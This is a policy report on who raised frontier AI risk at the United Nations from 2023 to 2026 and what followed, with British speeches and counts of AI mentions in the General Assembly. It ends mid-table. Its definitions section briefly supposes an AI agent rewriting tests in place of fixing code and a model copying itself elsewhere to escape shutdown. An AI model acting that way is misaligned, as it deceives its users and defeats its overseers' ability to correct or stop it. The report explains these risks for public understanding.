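# Who pressed frontier AI risk at the United Nations, and what came of it, 2023–2026

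## What is frontier AI risk, and how can anyone raise it at the UN?

Frontier AI risk is the risk of very large harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, either because people use them to do damage or because the models act in ways their makers cannot stop. Since 2023 a small number of governments, researchers and non-governmental organisations have asked the United Nations to take this risk seriously. Only the UN's 193 member states can vote in its General Assembly. Everyone else has to work through consultations, invitations and expert bodies, and most of these routes end in a document that no government has to follow.

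### The terms

General-purpose AI can do many different tasks. A large language model, for example, can draft contracts, repair software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas a program that looks for tumours in X-rays does only one job. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that led the field when the UN consultations opened in 2023 is no longer a frontier model in 2026.

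Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. For example, a programmer might ask an AI agent to make a faulty program pass its tests, and the agent might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. In this case, the programmer can notice and undo the change. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. A model might, for instance, copy itself to outside computers before its operators shut it down, and keep working there.

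Catastrophic risk is the risk of very many deaths or lasting damage to humanity. Existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction, is its extreme case. If a small group used a model to design and release a pathogen that killed millions, that would be a catastrophe without any loss of control, since the model would have done what its users wanted. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned in a press release from the United Nations (2026) that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". Two speakers at the UN can therefore both warn of catastrophe and have different remedies in mind. Limits on who may use a model help against malicious users but do little about a model that evades its developer.

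Diplomats seldom use this vocabulary in the texts they negotiate. They usually refer to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and anyone who wants loss of control on the agenda generally has to raise it under that heading.

### Written submissions, 2023–2024

The Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted in September 2024, gave outsiders their first broad opportunity to raise frontier AI risk at the UN. The Secretariat, the UN's civil service, explained the procedure in a guide, *Contribute to the Global Digital Compact* (2023). Any person or organisation could fill in an online form, in English, until 30 April 2023. The form listed seven themes, including AI regulation, and left room for others. The Secretariat promised to compile the answers and present them to member states, whose talks Rwanda and Sweden were then leading. Diplomats could therefore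 negotiate the Compact without reading the original submissions, which were public but not binding.

Many contributors also sent longer papers. The United Nations' list of these, *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact*, has more than 170 entries, including papers from China, the United States, Microsoft, Amnesty International and the LEGO Group. It also includes papers from two safety organisations, the Future of Life Institute and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. Safety organisations are non-governmental bodies whose main work is reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI or other long-term threats.

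Civil society groups found it harder to speak at meetings than to contribute in writing. In a letter that APC (the Association for Progressive Communications) published, groups complained that organisers had shortened the Compact's "deep dive" meetings. Civil society had mostly spoken near the end of earlier meetings, often around the fourth hour, so the cut mostly affected them.

A second way to raise the risk was through the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which António Guterres appointed on 26 October 2023 to recommend how the world should govern AI. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations and serving in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Before the first meeting, the office of Guterres's Envoy on Technology asked for papers of about 2,000 words, due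 before 30 September 2023. According to its notice, the United Nations' *Call for Papers on Global AI Governance*, the planning committee would read the papers and use them as background for the Body, with attribution. *Our vision for global AI governance*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), describes the invitation as going to experts in industry, governments, civil society and academia.

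The UN AI Advisory Body then published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), and asked the public to comment. The United Nations' launch announcement, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), gave individuals, groups and organisations until 31 March 2024. The commitment to contributors was weak: according to eTrade for all's *Interim Report* page, their inputs "may be considered" in the final report. The Body could only make recommendations, so even a submission that persuaded all its members would not have bound any state.

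The scale of that exercise matters for judging any one group's share of it. According to its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN AI Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions after the interim report, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. It also held 18 expert "deep dives" with more than 500 participants, polled 348 experts from 68 countries on AI risks, and surveyed around 120 on opportunities. The United Nations' summary page, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, gives totals of more than 2,000 participants and more than 50 consultation sessions, while the Body counted more than 40 "engagements".

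The total of 2,000 includes both people who wrote papers and people who sat in meetings, so it is better to measure shares of the written argument against the number of submissions. Ten safety organisations sending one paper each would have supplied less than 4 per cent of the submissions and made up less than 7 per cent of the organisations. The programme of deep dives also gave safety little prominence. It included sessions on agriculture, children, gender and standards, a faith-based session and three meetings on peace and security, but no session title named loss of control or the safety of advanced AI. Participants may have raised either subject in other sessions, most plausibly those on peace and security or the one on open source and the direction of the technology.

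### Speeches

The Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace and security, hears outside experts by invitation only. Its presidency rotates every month, and the government holding it has much influence over the agenda and who briefs. An invited company executive or researcher speaks directly to the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), usually in public and on the record. The Council can make decisions that bind all UN members if nine of its members vote in favour and no permanent member uses its veto, but it does not have to act on a briefing.

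The general debate, a week of speeches to the General Assembly each September, is open to even fewer people. Heads of state, heads of government and ministers speak, normally once per state, to an audience of other governments and the press. Researchers and safety organisations cannot speak, so they must persuade a government to raise the issue in its speech. The speech is evidence of what that government wants other governments to hear, but does not legally bind it.

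### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, 2025–2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two permanent channels for AI through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who write a yearly report on opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties that lasts up to two days.

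Outsiders could try to influence the design of both while diplomats were still drafting. The AI Policy Lab's *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (2025) dates from February, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) responded to the first draft, dated 19 March. These papers had to persuade the negotiating delegations, which were free to ignore them.

The surest way to raise a subject with the Panel is to be a member. The Secretary-General ran an open call for candidates, which drew more than 2,600 applications, as Digital Watch reported in *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. He proposed 40 names and the Assembly appointed the members, with no more than two sharing a nationality or affiliation. The Panel "may also consult informally" with outside experts, but it chooses which ones. Governments receive the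 annual report at the Dialogue, and the Panel's Co-Chairs also answer to the Assembly in up to two sessions a year. Member states required the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel may describe a danger but may not tell governments what to do about it.

The Dialogue is more open. Governments, civil society, academics and technical experts could send written input until 30 April 2026, as the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reported in *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Some groups also spoke at an informal consultation on 18 March, among them MAP-AI, whose *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue* (2026) is available as a text. The input went first to the two Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who were preparing the programme. Frontier risk fit best under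 "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", one of their four proposed themes. The other three covered AI's social and economic effects, unequal access and human rights.

More than 3,000 people came to Geneva for the Dialogue on 6–7 July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The meeting produced a non-binding summary, which the Co-Chairs drafted on their own responsibility. The 2027 Dialogue could have somewhat more influence, because the Assembly has asked its Co-Chairs to hold talks among governments on "common understandings", which will feed into a review of the Compact.

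### Input, negotiated text and votes

Submissions, speeches and expert reports are all input. Whoever writes them can include what they like without anyone else's agreement. A negotiated text is a resolution or compact whose wording member states agree or vote on, so every phrase has to survive any objections from governments.

Resolution 79/325 and the work of the two new bodies, the Panel and the Dialogue, are limited to the "non-military domain". In the opening paragraph of a June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), that phrase described the Compact's commitments. Negotiators had turned it into a limit on the resolution and both bodies by the United Nations draft of 17 July. A military AI system that escaped its operators would therefore fall outside both bodies' remit, however closely it resembled a civilian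 one.

The Assembly decides by consensus or by vote. Consensus means that no state asks for a vote, though some may still have reservations, which delegations often read out afterwards. The UN General Assembly's record lists resolution 79/325 as "Adopted without vote", and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), described the same event as adoption by consensus. A single state cannot block a text by refusing to join the consensus, because the others can always vote and win. But sponsors usually want the appearance of unity, which gives reluctant governments leverage over the wording.

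If a state calls for a vote, each member has one vote and none has a veto. Most resolutions need a simple majority of the members present and voting. "Important questions", which under the UN Charter include recommendations on peace and security, need two thirds. Abstentions do not count as votes. A resolution with 80 states in favour, 20 against and 93 abstaining therefore passes under either rule, even though fewer than half the members supported it. Many drafts go first to one of six main committees, where all 193 members also sit and a simple majority is enough, and then to the full Assembly. A vote also shows researchers what position each state took.

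Even an adopted resolution has limited legal force. The Assembly can bind the UN itself, for example by creating a panel, appointing its members and settling the budget. Its resolutions are generally recommendations to states, and the Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty. Within the UN, only a treaty that governments ratified or a binding Security Council decision could oblige them to restrain a frontier AI developer.

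### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2023 | Online submissions to the Global Digital Compact close |
| 18 July 2023 | The Security Council holds its first meeting on AI, under the United Kingdom's presidency |
| September 2023 | The call for papers for the Advisory Body closes |
| 26 October 2023 | The Secretary-General appoints the Advisory Body |
| 21 December 2023 | The Advisory Body publishes its interim report |
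| 31 March 2024 | Announced deadline for comments on the interim report |
| September 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes its final report; member states adopt the Compact on 22 September |
| 26 August 2025 | The Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue |
| 30 April 2026 | Announced deadline for written input to the first Dialogue |
| 1 July 2026 | The Scientific Panel releases its preliminary report |
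| 6–7 July 2026 | The first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva |
| September 2026 | Frontier AI dominates the opening week of the General Assembly |
| November 2026 | A vote on AI in an Assembly committee splits the membership |
| May 2027 | Planned date of the second Global Dialogue, in New York |

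## What did the United Kingdom argue at the UN, and did it keep arguing it?

The United Kingdom first put AI on the Security Council's formal agenda in July 2023. Two months later, its deputy prime minister told the General Assembly that people might lose control of advanced AI. British ministers were still talking about AI at the UN in September 2026, by then under a third prime minister, but they said less about loss of control and more about misuse, disinformation and resilience. The government raised human control again in November 2026, in its plans for the G20, a group of large economies, rather than at the UN.

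### Why Britain called the first Council meeting

Britain held the Council's rotating presidency in July 2023 and had its foreign secretary chair meetings on two subjects, Ukraine and AI. In an interview for PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023), deputy ambassador James Kariuki said Britain chose these subjects because it wanted to deal with the greatest threats to peace "of today and tomorrow" and to rally countries around future technologies.

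The meeting was part of a wider British campaign, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing from the independent organisation Security Council Report. The government had published a white paper on regulating AI in March, and on 7 June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced that Britain would host the first major summit on AI safety that autumn.

Britain also had commercial and diplomatic reasons. The UK Government's *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation*, a press release from the day of the meeting, promoted the coming summit and a national AI sector that employed more than 50,000 people and added an estimated £3.7 billion to the economy. Massoud (2023), in *UK's Cleverly says nations must work together on AI governance*, reported that London wanted a global leadership role in setting limits on AI. Britain could want that role and still believe the danger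 was real. But a government that hoped to attract the leading companies had a reason to prefer testing their models to stopping them, and British ministers later proposed testing.

### The concept note and Cleverly's speech

Before such a meeting the presidency circulates a concept note, a short paper on what the members should discuss. Ambassador Barbara Woodward (2023) sent out the British note in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (S/2023/528). It began with how AI could help the UN monitor ceasefires, clear mines and predict where people will flee. The part on risks opened with a warning from "many leading experts" that more general AI, "as yet undeveloped", might endanger humanity. It then listed "AI frontier risks", namely biosecurity, cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction. All of these involve people using AI to do harm.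 The note did not describe AI acting against its operators, though the experts' warning could include that.

The note ended with three questions for members:

- How could they promote safe and responsible AI while using it for development?
- How could AI improve the UN's work for peace, and what protection would peace operations need from its effects?
- How could the Council better monitor and prevent the risk that AI would worsen conflicts?

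A delegation could fully answer all three questions without discussing whether people would be able to control advanced AI. The note also proposed no resolution for members to vote on.

Foreign Secretary James Cleverly's speech, *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, followed the note closely. He warned that AI could upset the strategic balance between states, spread disinformation faster, and help governments or armed groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. He then set out four principles for AI: it should be open, supporting freedom and democracy; responsible, consistent with human rights and the rule of law; secure, meaning "safe and predictable by design"; and resilient, with public trust and protection for critical systems. Only the third principle comes close to addressing loss of control, since a system that is predictable by design should rarely surprise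 its operators.

Cleverly called for global governance of AI but did not ask for a UN body to provide it, although PassBlue's headline had suggested that Britain wanted global oversight through the UN. António Guterres, who spoke earlier in the meeting, had welcomed calls for a new UN entity inspired by models such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Cleverly did not take up the idea. He praised work already under way at UNESCO, the OECD, the G7 and elsewhere, and said Britain would bring world leaders together in the autumn.

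### How other states answered

The Council had first heard from two outside experts, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. When the states replied, China addressed loss of control more directly than Britain had. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Ambassador Zhang Jun wanted to stop the technology "running away from us like a wild horse". He said the world should prevent "risks beyond human control" and people must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments".

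Zhang also supported a central role for the UN and controls on dangerous AI, but he complained about access to technology. He said certain developed countries were building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing the technological progress of others. He was probably referring to the United States, which had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Those were the controls that most affected China's own industry.

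The United States spoke mainly about misuse. Its representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, listed disinformation, bias, cyber operations and human rights abuses. He described voluntary guidelines for companies and a proposed political declaration on military AI as remedies. He said military AI must be accountable to a human chain of command, but he did not discuss civilian AI escaping control. He welcomed further talks in the Council, including on when it should act against misuse by governments or armed groups.

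Russia doubted that the Council should be discussing AI at all. *Statement by Chargé d'Affaires of the Russian Federation Dmitry Polyanskiy* argued that too little was known about the technology and called attempts to establish a general link between AI and threats to peace "somewhat far-fetched". Polyanskiy claimed that even the British concept note admitted to having no concrete arguments for such a link, but the note contains no such admission. He also read out an answer he had obtained from an AI system and said that it supported his view, but the answer began by stating that AI could pose a certain threat to international peace, and then listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation.

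His other objections had more substance. Specialised UN groups were already discussing autonomous weapons and the security of information technology, so a Council debate might duplicate their work. He thought scientists should first establish what the risks were, which might take more than a year. Russia also opposed any "supra-national oversight bodies" for AI, and as a permanent member it could veto a binding Council decision to create one.

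Brazil and Ghana also had doubts about the forum, as Security Council Report had predicted some members would, but neither dismissed the danger. The table shows how six of the elected members answered.

| State | On the Council's role | On the dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Should stay vigilant but not "overly securitize" AI; the General Assembly is the better forum | AI combined with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |
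| Ghana | Should not keep the development of principles to itself | Autonomous weapons outside human control; disinformation |
| Switzerland | Should monitor AI and take its lead on law from the General Assembly | Disinformation; biased data |
| Malta | Should push for strong governance | Cyberattacks, disinformation, autonomous weapons |
| Mozambique | Took no clear position | Models that exceed their creators' control; possible catastrophe |
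| Ecuador | Cannot neglect the use of robots in conflict | Autonomous weapons; whether AI's discoveries will serve people or destroy them |

At the meeting Britain had called, Mozambique and Ecuador were more willing than Britain to discuss binding rules on AI. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. Ecuador wanted a legally binding framework without waiting for such evidence.

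The Millennium Project's *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*, a commentary from a futures-research organisation, made related criticisms of the discussion. It said that some speakers had mentioned future AI without explaining why it would need different rules from existing narrow systems, and that nobody had mentioned governments' own AI programmes, as if only companies were building the technology. The first criticism also applies to the British note. It mentioned the danger of more general AI in one sentence, but its questions were about AI as a whole.

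### Dowden's speech to the General Assembly

Britain made a much fuller case on 22 September 2023, in the General Assembly's general debate. Sunak did not attend, so his deputy, Oliver Dowden, spoke in his place (Wingate, 2023, *AI advances outstripping global regulation, Oliver Dowden to warn at UN*). Dowden dealt quickly with climate change, development, migration and Ukraine, and spent the rest of his speech on AI (Dowden, 2023, *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*).

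Dowden said that the main risks of frontier AI would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". Misuse is deliberate harm, such as a cyberattack. Dowden did not define misadventure, but the word normally means an accident. For example, an AI system might misread a sensor and shut down a power station, without anyone intending harm or the system pursuing a goal of its own. He was explicit about where misalignment could lead, saying that the British summit would look at "the danger of losing control of the machines themselves", and Cleverly had not raised any such danger in July.

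Dowden supported the warning with the companies' own plans. He said their stated aim was to build superintelligence, which he described as AI that strives to surpass human intelligence in every possible way, and that some of the people working on it thought it was only a few years away. Yet the developers could not explain why their existing systems behaved as they did, or predict what they would do. If both claims were true, companies were trying to build something more capable than people before they understood the weaker systems they already had. Governments would then have to prepare in advance, because regulating the technology after seeing its effects, as they usually do, would be too late.

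Dowden also anticipated the objection that this was science fiction. He replied by quoting a statement, signed by hundreds of AI developers and academics, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. He called this an "expert consensus", which went too far. The signatures show that many informed people took the risk seriously, but not what the experts who didn't sign thought.

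Dowden nevertheless rejected the "entreaties" that some experts had made earlier in the year. He was almost certainly referring to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. Dowden did not believe that "we can hold back the tide" because, he said, companies and countries had already entered a global race.

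That is a good reason to think one country could not stop AI development by itself, but a weaker reason to think governments could not slow it down together, and the General Assembly was an obvious place to ask them to. Dowden treated the race as a fact to which governments had to adapt, even though their own decisions had partly caused it. There was a practical argument for his position, though. Guterres had told the Council in July that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world leaving very little trace. Without a way to check compliance, a pause might have restrained only the countries that kept their word.

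Dowden said he was proud that Yoshua Bengio had joined Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that tested advanced models. Bengio had signed the letter calling for a pause. The government accepted his view that the danger was serious but rejected a pause.

Dowden wanted governments to develop rules in parallel with the technology and to test models themselves, since companies "must not mark their own homework". The Taskforce would carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. He hoped it would become a permanent institution with something to offer other countries. Testing alone cannot keep a dangerous model off the market or shut it down, and Dowden did not say who would have the power to do so.

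He also did not ask the UN to do anything in particular. He named it as one place where Britain worked with "like-minded allies", along with the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. He mentioned neither the Global Digital Compact, then under preparation, nor the Advisory Body that Guterres was about to appoint, so the speech gave other delegations no British proposal to support in the Compact negotiations. He conceded that governments might not yet know "the fora" in which to settle these questions. The Associated Press report in The Independent treated the speech as a bid for British leadership and a preview of the November summit, which is a fair reading.

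### Did the Bletchley summit help or hurt the British effort at the UN?

Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Dowden had told the General Assembly that the aim was a common understanding of the most extreme risks and of how the world should confront them. He wanted to hold further meetings more than once a year because the technology was moving so quickly. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence. Bengio chairs the report, and its secretariat is in the UK.

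This work probably helped at the UN. Mozambique had made a treaty conditional on credible evidence, and Polyanskiy had asked for a scientific assessment before any political decision. The report addressed the gap both had pointed out, though either might have rejected a review that Britain organised. The report also gave Bengio a position from which to speak to governments. He was one of the experts who briefed the Security Council in September 2025 and now co-chairs the UN's own Scientific Panel.

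On the other hand, the Bletchley summit gave British ministers somewhere other than the UN to take their proposals. Cleverly and Dowden both announced it in New York, and Dowden left detailed discussion of loss of control to the summit. As host, Britain could also choose whom to invite, whereas every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly. It invited China, which attended, so the summit was not simply one of the "exclusive small clubs" Zhang had complained about. But Dowden had told the Assembly that it was important to build testing capacity in "liberal, democratic countries", which was unlikely to reassure governments outside that group.

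The Bletchley summit probably took ministers' time and ideas away from the UN, but it is unlikely to have prevented a UN decision that was within reach. Britain might not have pressed harder in New York without the summit. In July, months before Bletchley, Cleverly spoke to the Council and did not pursue the Secretary-General's suggestion for a new UN body. Russia would have resisted any strong body in the Council, and Brazil and Ghana wanted the wider UN membership to lead. British diplomats may have argued for more in private negotiations that public speeches don't reflect.

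### From loss of control to resilience, 2023–2025

Six weeks after Bletchley, a British official spoke about AI in the Council again, at an "Arria-formula" meeting called by the United Arab Emirates and Albania. These meetings are informal and produce no formal decisions. Mungo Woodifield's statement, *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI*, was mostly about disinformation. He said that AI made it easier, quicker and cheaper to spread falsehoods in hundreds of languages, and that billions of people were expected to vote the following year. He repeated Cleverly's four principles but not Dowden's warning about misalignment.

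He mentioned the Bletchley summit, but said only that states there had recognised an urgent need to deal with deceptive content. In September Dowden had presented the same summit as a response to the most extreme risks. The change is weak evidence of a retreat, because disinformation was the topic of the day's meeting, which other governments had organised, and Britain had sent a spokesperson rather than a minister. But the statement does show that British officials did not routinely raise loss of control when they spoke about AI at the UN, even while Sunak was still in office.

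Labour won the general election in July 2024, and Keir Starmer became prime minister. His government kept the AI Safety Institute, which had begun as a testing team set up by Sunak, but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name fit the government's emphasis on crime, cyberattacks and weapons.

Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy told the Security Council in September 2025, in a speech titled *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, that "superintelligence is on the horizon". He expected it to be able to operate, coordinate and act "on our behalf". He was more definite about the pace of the technology than Dowden, who had described superintelligence as the companies' goal.

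That last phrase describes a system that still works for people. The dangers Lammy went on to name were new chemical and biological weapons in the hands of "malign actors", disinformation, miscalculation between states, unintended escalation, and chatbots that stir up conflict. Most of these come from people using AI badly or for bad purposes. He had just predicted the arrival of superintelligent AI, but he did not raise the possibility that it might pursue aims nobody had given it.

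His remedy also differed from Dowden's. "There is only one way forward", he said, and that was resilience, by which he meant learning to use AI tools and embedding them safely in society. Resilience is a sensible answer to harms from which a country can recover, such as a cyberattack on a hospital with good backups. But it offers much less protection against an AI system that nobody can switch off, or a single attack that kills millions of people. A government would need to prevent those harms, which is why Dowden had wanted to understand the extreme risks in advance.

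Lammy's audience explains some of the difference. He was speaking in a debate on peace and security, and he welcomed a recent report by the Secretary-General on military AI, so escalation was a natural subject. He also praised the work of the AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report. So Britain was still funding research into advanced AI, but Lammy presented that research to the Council as part of a programme for adapting to the technology.

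### Britain turns to the G20, 2026

Andy Burnham gave his first General Assembly speech as prime minister on 22 September 2026. The opening part of *PM speech at UNGA* (Burnham, 2026) deals with Brexit, defence and Russian disinformation. He said the Kremlin spent around £1.3 billion a year on manipulating information and that AI would "multiply the threat". Here he continued the argument Woodifield had made in 2023, adding a named adversary and a new remedy, a National Centre for Information Defence. Russia rejected the allegations.

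Burnham said that governments must heed the warnings about AI, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*, though he had also said that he did not want to be a "doom-monger". He proposed a single set of global principles and standards to ensure transparency, government access to AI models and safe development. He said that elected governments, not technology companies, should make the fundamental decisions. His office added that Britain expected complete visibility of new frontier models. The harder part of the plan, according to the Associated Press in Mint's *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded*, was persuading the companies, as well as other countries, to accept the rules.

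On the following day Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband addressed the Security Council, at a meeting that France had called. In the FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Foreign Office's text of the speech, he said that the founders of the technology feared its ability to do harm and that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. He proposed three measures:

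- Safety: rigorous tests for frontier models, and a system of assurance so that others could trust the results.
- Transparency: enough visibility for governments to assess what the companies were doing. The leading companies had already promised this, and Miliband wanted to hold them to it.
- Resilience: better cyber defences and protection for infrastructure and financial systems, in case people misused a model that had passed its tests.

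This programme was more practical than anything Britain had put to the UN in 2023, and it restored the emphasis on testing that Lammy's speech had largely lacked. It was weaker on stopping dangers than on revealing them. Transparency could show a government that a company's model deceives its testers, but the government would still need legal authority to prevent the model's release. Burnham and Miliband wanted global standards that might eventually provide for this, but they didn't say how anyone would enforce them.

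The other large powers disagreed widely on AI regulation. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that the United States opposed a global regulatory body and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. France called for an international framework to regulate AI, while China asked for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. Britain's call for common standards fell between these positions, since such standards do not require a global regulator. UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI* (2026) reported that leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for mandatory safety measures just before the Assembly opened, but neither the United States nor China supported the idea.

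Burnham and Miliband both said Britain would continue the work in the G20, which it chairs in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, described a plan for Britain to act as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement there. Burnham thought Britain's close ties with the United States, improving relations with the EU and reasonable relations with China and India suited it to that role.

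The choice has clear advantages for a British government. The G20 presidency lasts a year, compared with a month in the Security Council, and the host has much more control over the agenda. The United States, China and India are all members. But Russia is also a member, and the G20 works by consensus, so an American or Russian objection could cause as much difficulty in Manchester as in New York. G20 declarations are also not binding. Most of the UN's 193 members have no G20 seat of their own, which matters for a plan meant to produce a single set of standards for the world.

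On 30 November 2026 Burnham put human control of advanced AI at the centre of the G20 plan. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reported that his proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The call for human intervention responds to a danger close to the one Dowden had described to the General Assembly three years earlier. Dowden had offered a summit to discuss that danger, whereas Burnham proposed commitments that governments will have to accept or refuse at the G20 in 2027.

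## How often have world leaders spoken of AI catastrophe in the General Assembly?

Most world leaders now mention AI in the General Assembly's general debate, but few warn that people could lose control of it. According to the Assembly's president, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI in 2026, compared with five in 2022. In 2023, around 39 speeches mentioned AI, but on a strict reading only the speakers from Israel and the United Kingdom said that machines might escape human control.

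A count of speeches that mention AI is easily mistaken for a count of speeches that warn about it. Japan's prime minister, for example, told the Assembly in 2026 that her country intended to host an AI summit, which counts as a mention but not a warning.

### Speeches that mention AI

The available figures come from several people and organisations, who counted in different ways. The earliest is from António Guterres, who told the Assembly in September 2023 that when he raised AI there in 2017, only two other leaders "even uttered the term". He did not cite a count to support this.

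The main figures for 2022 and 2026 come from Khalilur Rahman, president of the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. According to a summary of his closing speech in Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), he said that 128 delegations had raised AI, compared with only five in 2022. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reported two other figures for 2026. Rahman's spokesperson, Melissa Summer, gave a preliminary estimate that more than 60 per cent of speakers had mentioned AI, and an analysis by an unnamed author found that 122 countries had mentioned it.

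Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* found AI in 39 speeches in 2023. Digital Watch used an AI system to process the speeches and human experts to refine the results, but its newsletter does not explain how much a speaker had to say about AI for the speech to count. Accounts of the next two years are vaguer. Just Security, a law and policy journal, called AI "a key topic" in 2024, and International Intrigue's *UNGA 2025* (2025) reported that "dozens of speakers" had discussed it.

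| Debate | Mentions of AI | Who counted, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Guterres and two other leaders | Guterres, from memory in 2023 |
| 2022 | 5 delegations | Rahman, in 2026, without a method |
| 2023 | 39 speeches | Digital Watch, with an AI system and human experts |
| 2024 | No total | Just Security, in a general description |
| 2025 | "Dozens of speakers" | International Intrigue, in a general description |
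| 2026 | More than 60% of speakers | Summer, as a preliminary estimate |
| 2026 | 122 countries | An analysis in Anews, without an author or method |
| 2026 | 128 of 194 speakers | Rahman, at the close of the debate |

The three figures for 2026 are consistent, since 122 is 63 per cent of 194 and 128 is 66 per cent, but they may not be independent. Other articles also give 128, including the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) and SDGCounting and Kickert's article in *AI at UNGA* (2026). Both of these took the number from the UN, so their agreement doesn't make Rahman's figure any more certain.

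Rahman also said that more delegations had raised AI than climate change. But his spokesperson, Summer, told reporters that nearly three-quarters of participants had highlighted climate challenges. That would be about 145 speakers, compared with the 128 who mentioned AI. The two officials may have been using different definitions, since "climate challenges" could include a drought or a storm in a speech that never used the words "climate change". Without the underlying lists, the claim that AI overtook climate change in 2026 is doubtful.

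The rise between 2022 and 2023 is easier to believe. The 2022 debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Digital Watch attributed a sharp increase the following year mainly to that release. The size of the increase is less certain because different people counted the two years. If Rahman's office searched only for "artificial intelligence" and Digital Watch also included speeches about algorithms, part of the growth from five to 39 would come from the difference in method.

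A mention can also be very short. Digital Watch calculated that digital subjects of all kinds made up 2.51 per cent of the text of the 2023 speeches. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2017) reports that general debate speeches from 1970 to 2014 averaged 123 sentences. In a speech of that length, 2.51 per cent is about three sentences, covering AI, cybercrime, internet access and every other digital subject. Speeches varied widely, however, and Oliver Dowden spent most of the British one on AI.

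The UN's communications department used AI software to analyse 178 of the 2023 General Assembly speeches and find out what governments cared about. Climate, development and peace came first worldwide, according to UN News' *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns*. AI was among the prominent subjects in only one of the five regional groups, Western European and other states.

### Speeches that warn of losing control

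Digital Watch's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023) comes close to a count of that year's warnings of catastrophe. It sorted remarks on AI by subject, and under the heading "Existential threat?" it listed four countries: Israel, Malta, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and the United Kingdom.

Malta does not belong on that list. Digital Watch quoted its speaker as saying that it "can often seem like society has lost control", but he was describing a fear in order to dismiss it. He went on to complain of "deluded media headlines about the machines taking over" and told leaders to use AI for the common good, "not fear it as a coming catastrophe". A search for phrases such as "lost control" would make the same mistake. Somebody has to read the sentences and sort them by a fixed rule, such as this one:

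- **No risk:** the speaker presents AI only as a benefit, a plan or a subject for cooperation.
- **Present harm:** the speaker names a problem that AI already causes or soon could, such as lost jobs, disinformation, unequal access or autonomous weapons.
- **Grave danger:** the speaker warns of very great harm, but does not say that people would lose control of AI. The warning may be vague, or it may concern a particular misuse such as the design of a bioweapon.
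- **Loss of control:** the speaker says that machines could escape human control or that humanity could die out.

Each speech goes into the most serious category that any of its sentences reaches. Raising a danger only to reject it does not count as a warning. The word "existential" alone does not put a speech in the last category, because leaders also use it for dangers that would not end humanity, as island states do for rising seas.

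Under this rule, 13 of the 2023 speeches come out as follows:

| Speaker | Remark on AI | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | "Self-taught machines could eventually control humans" | Loss of control |
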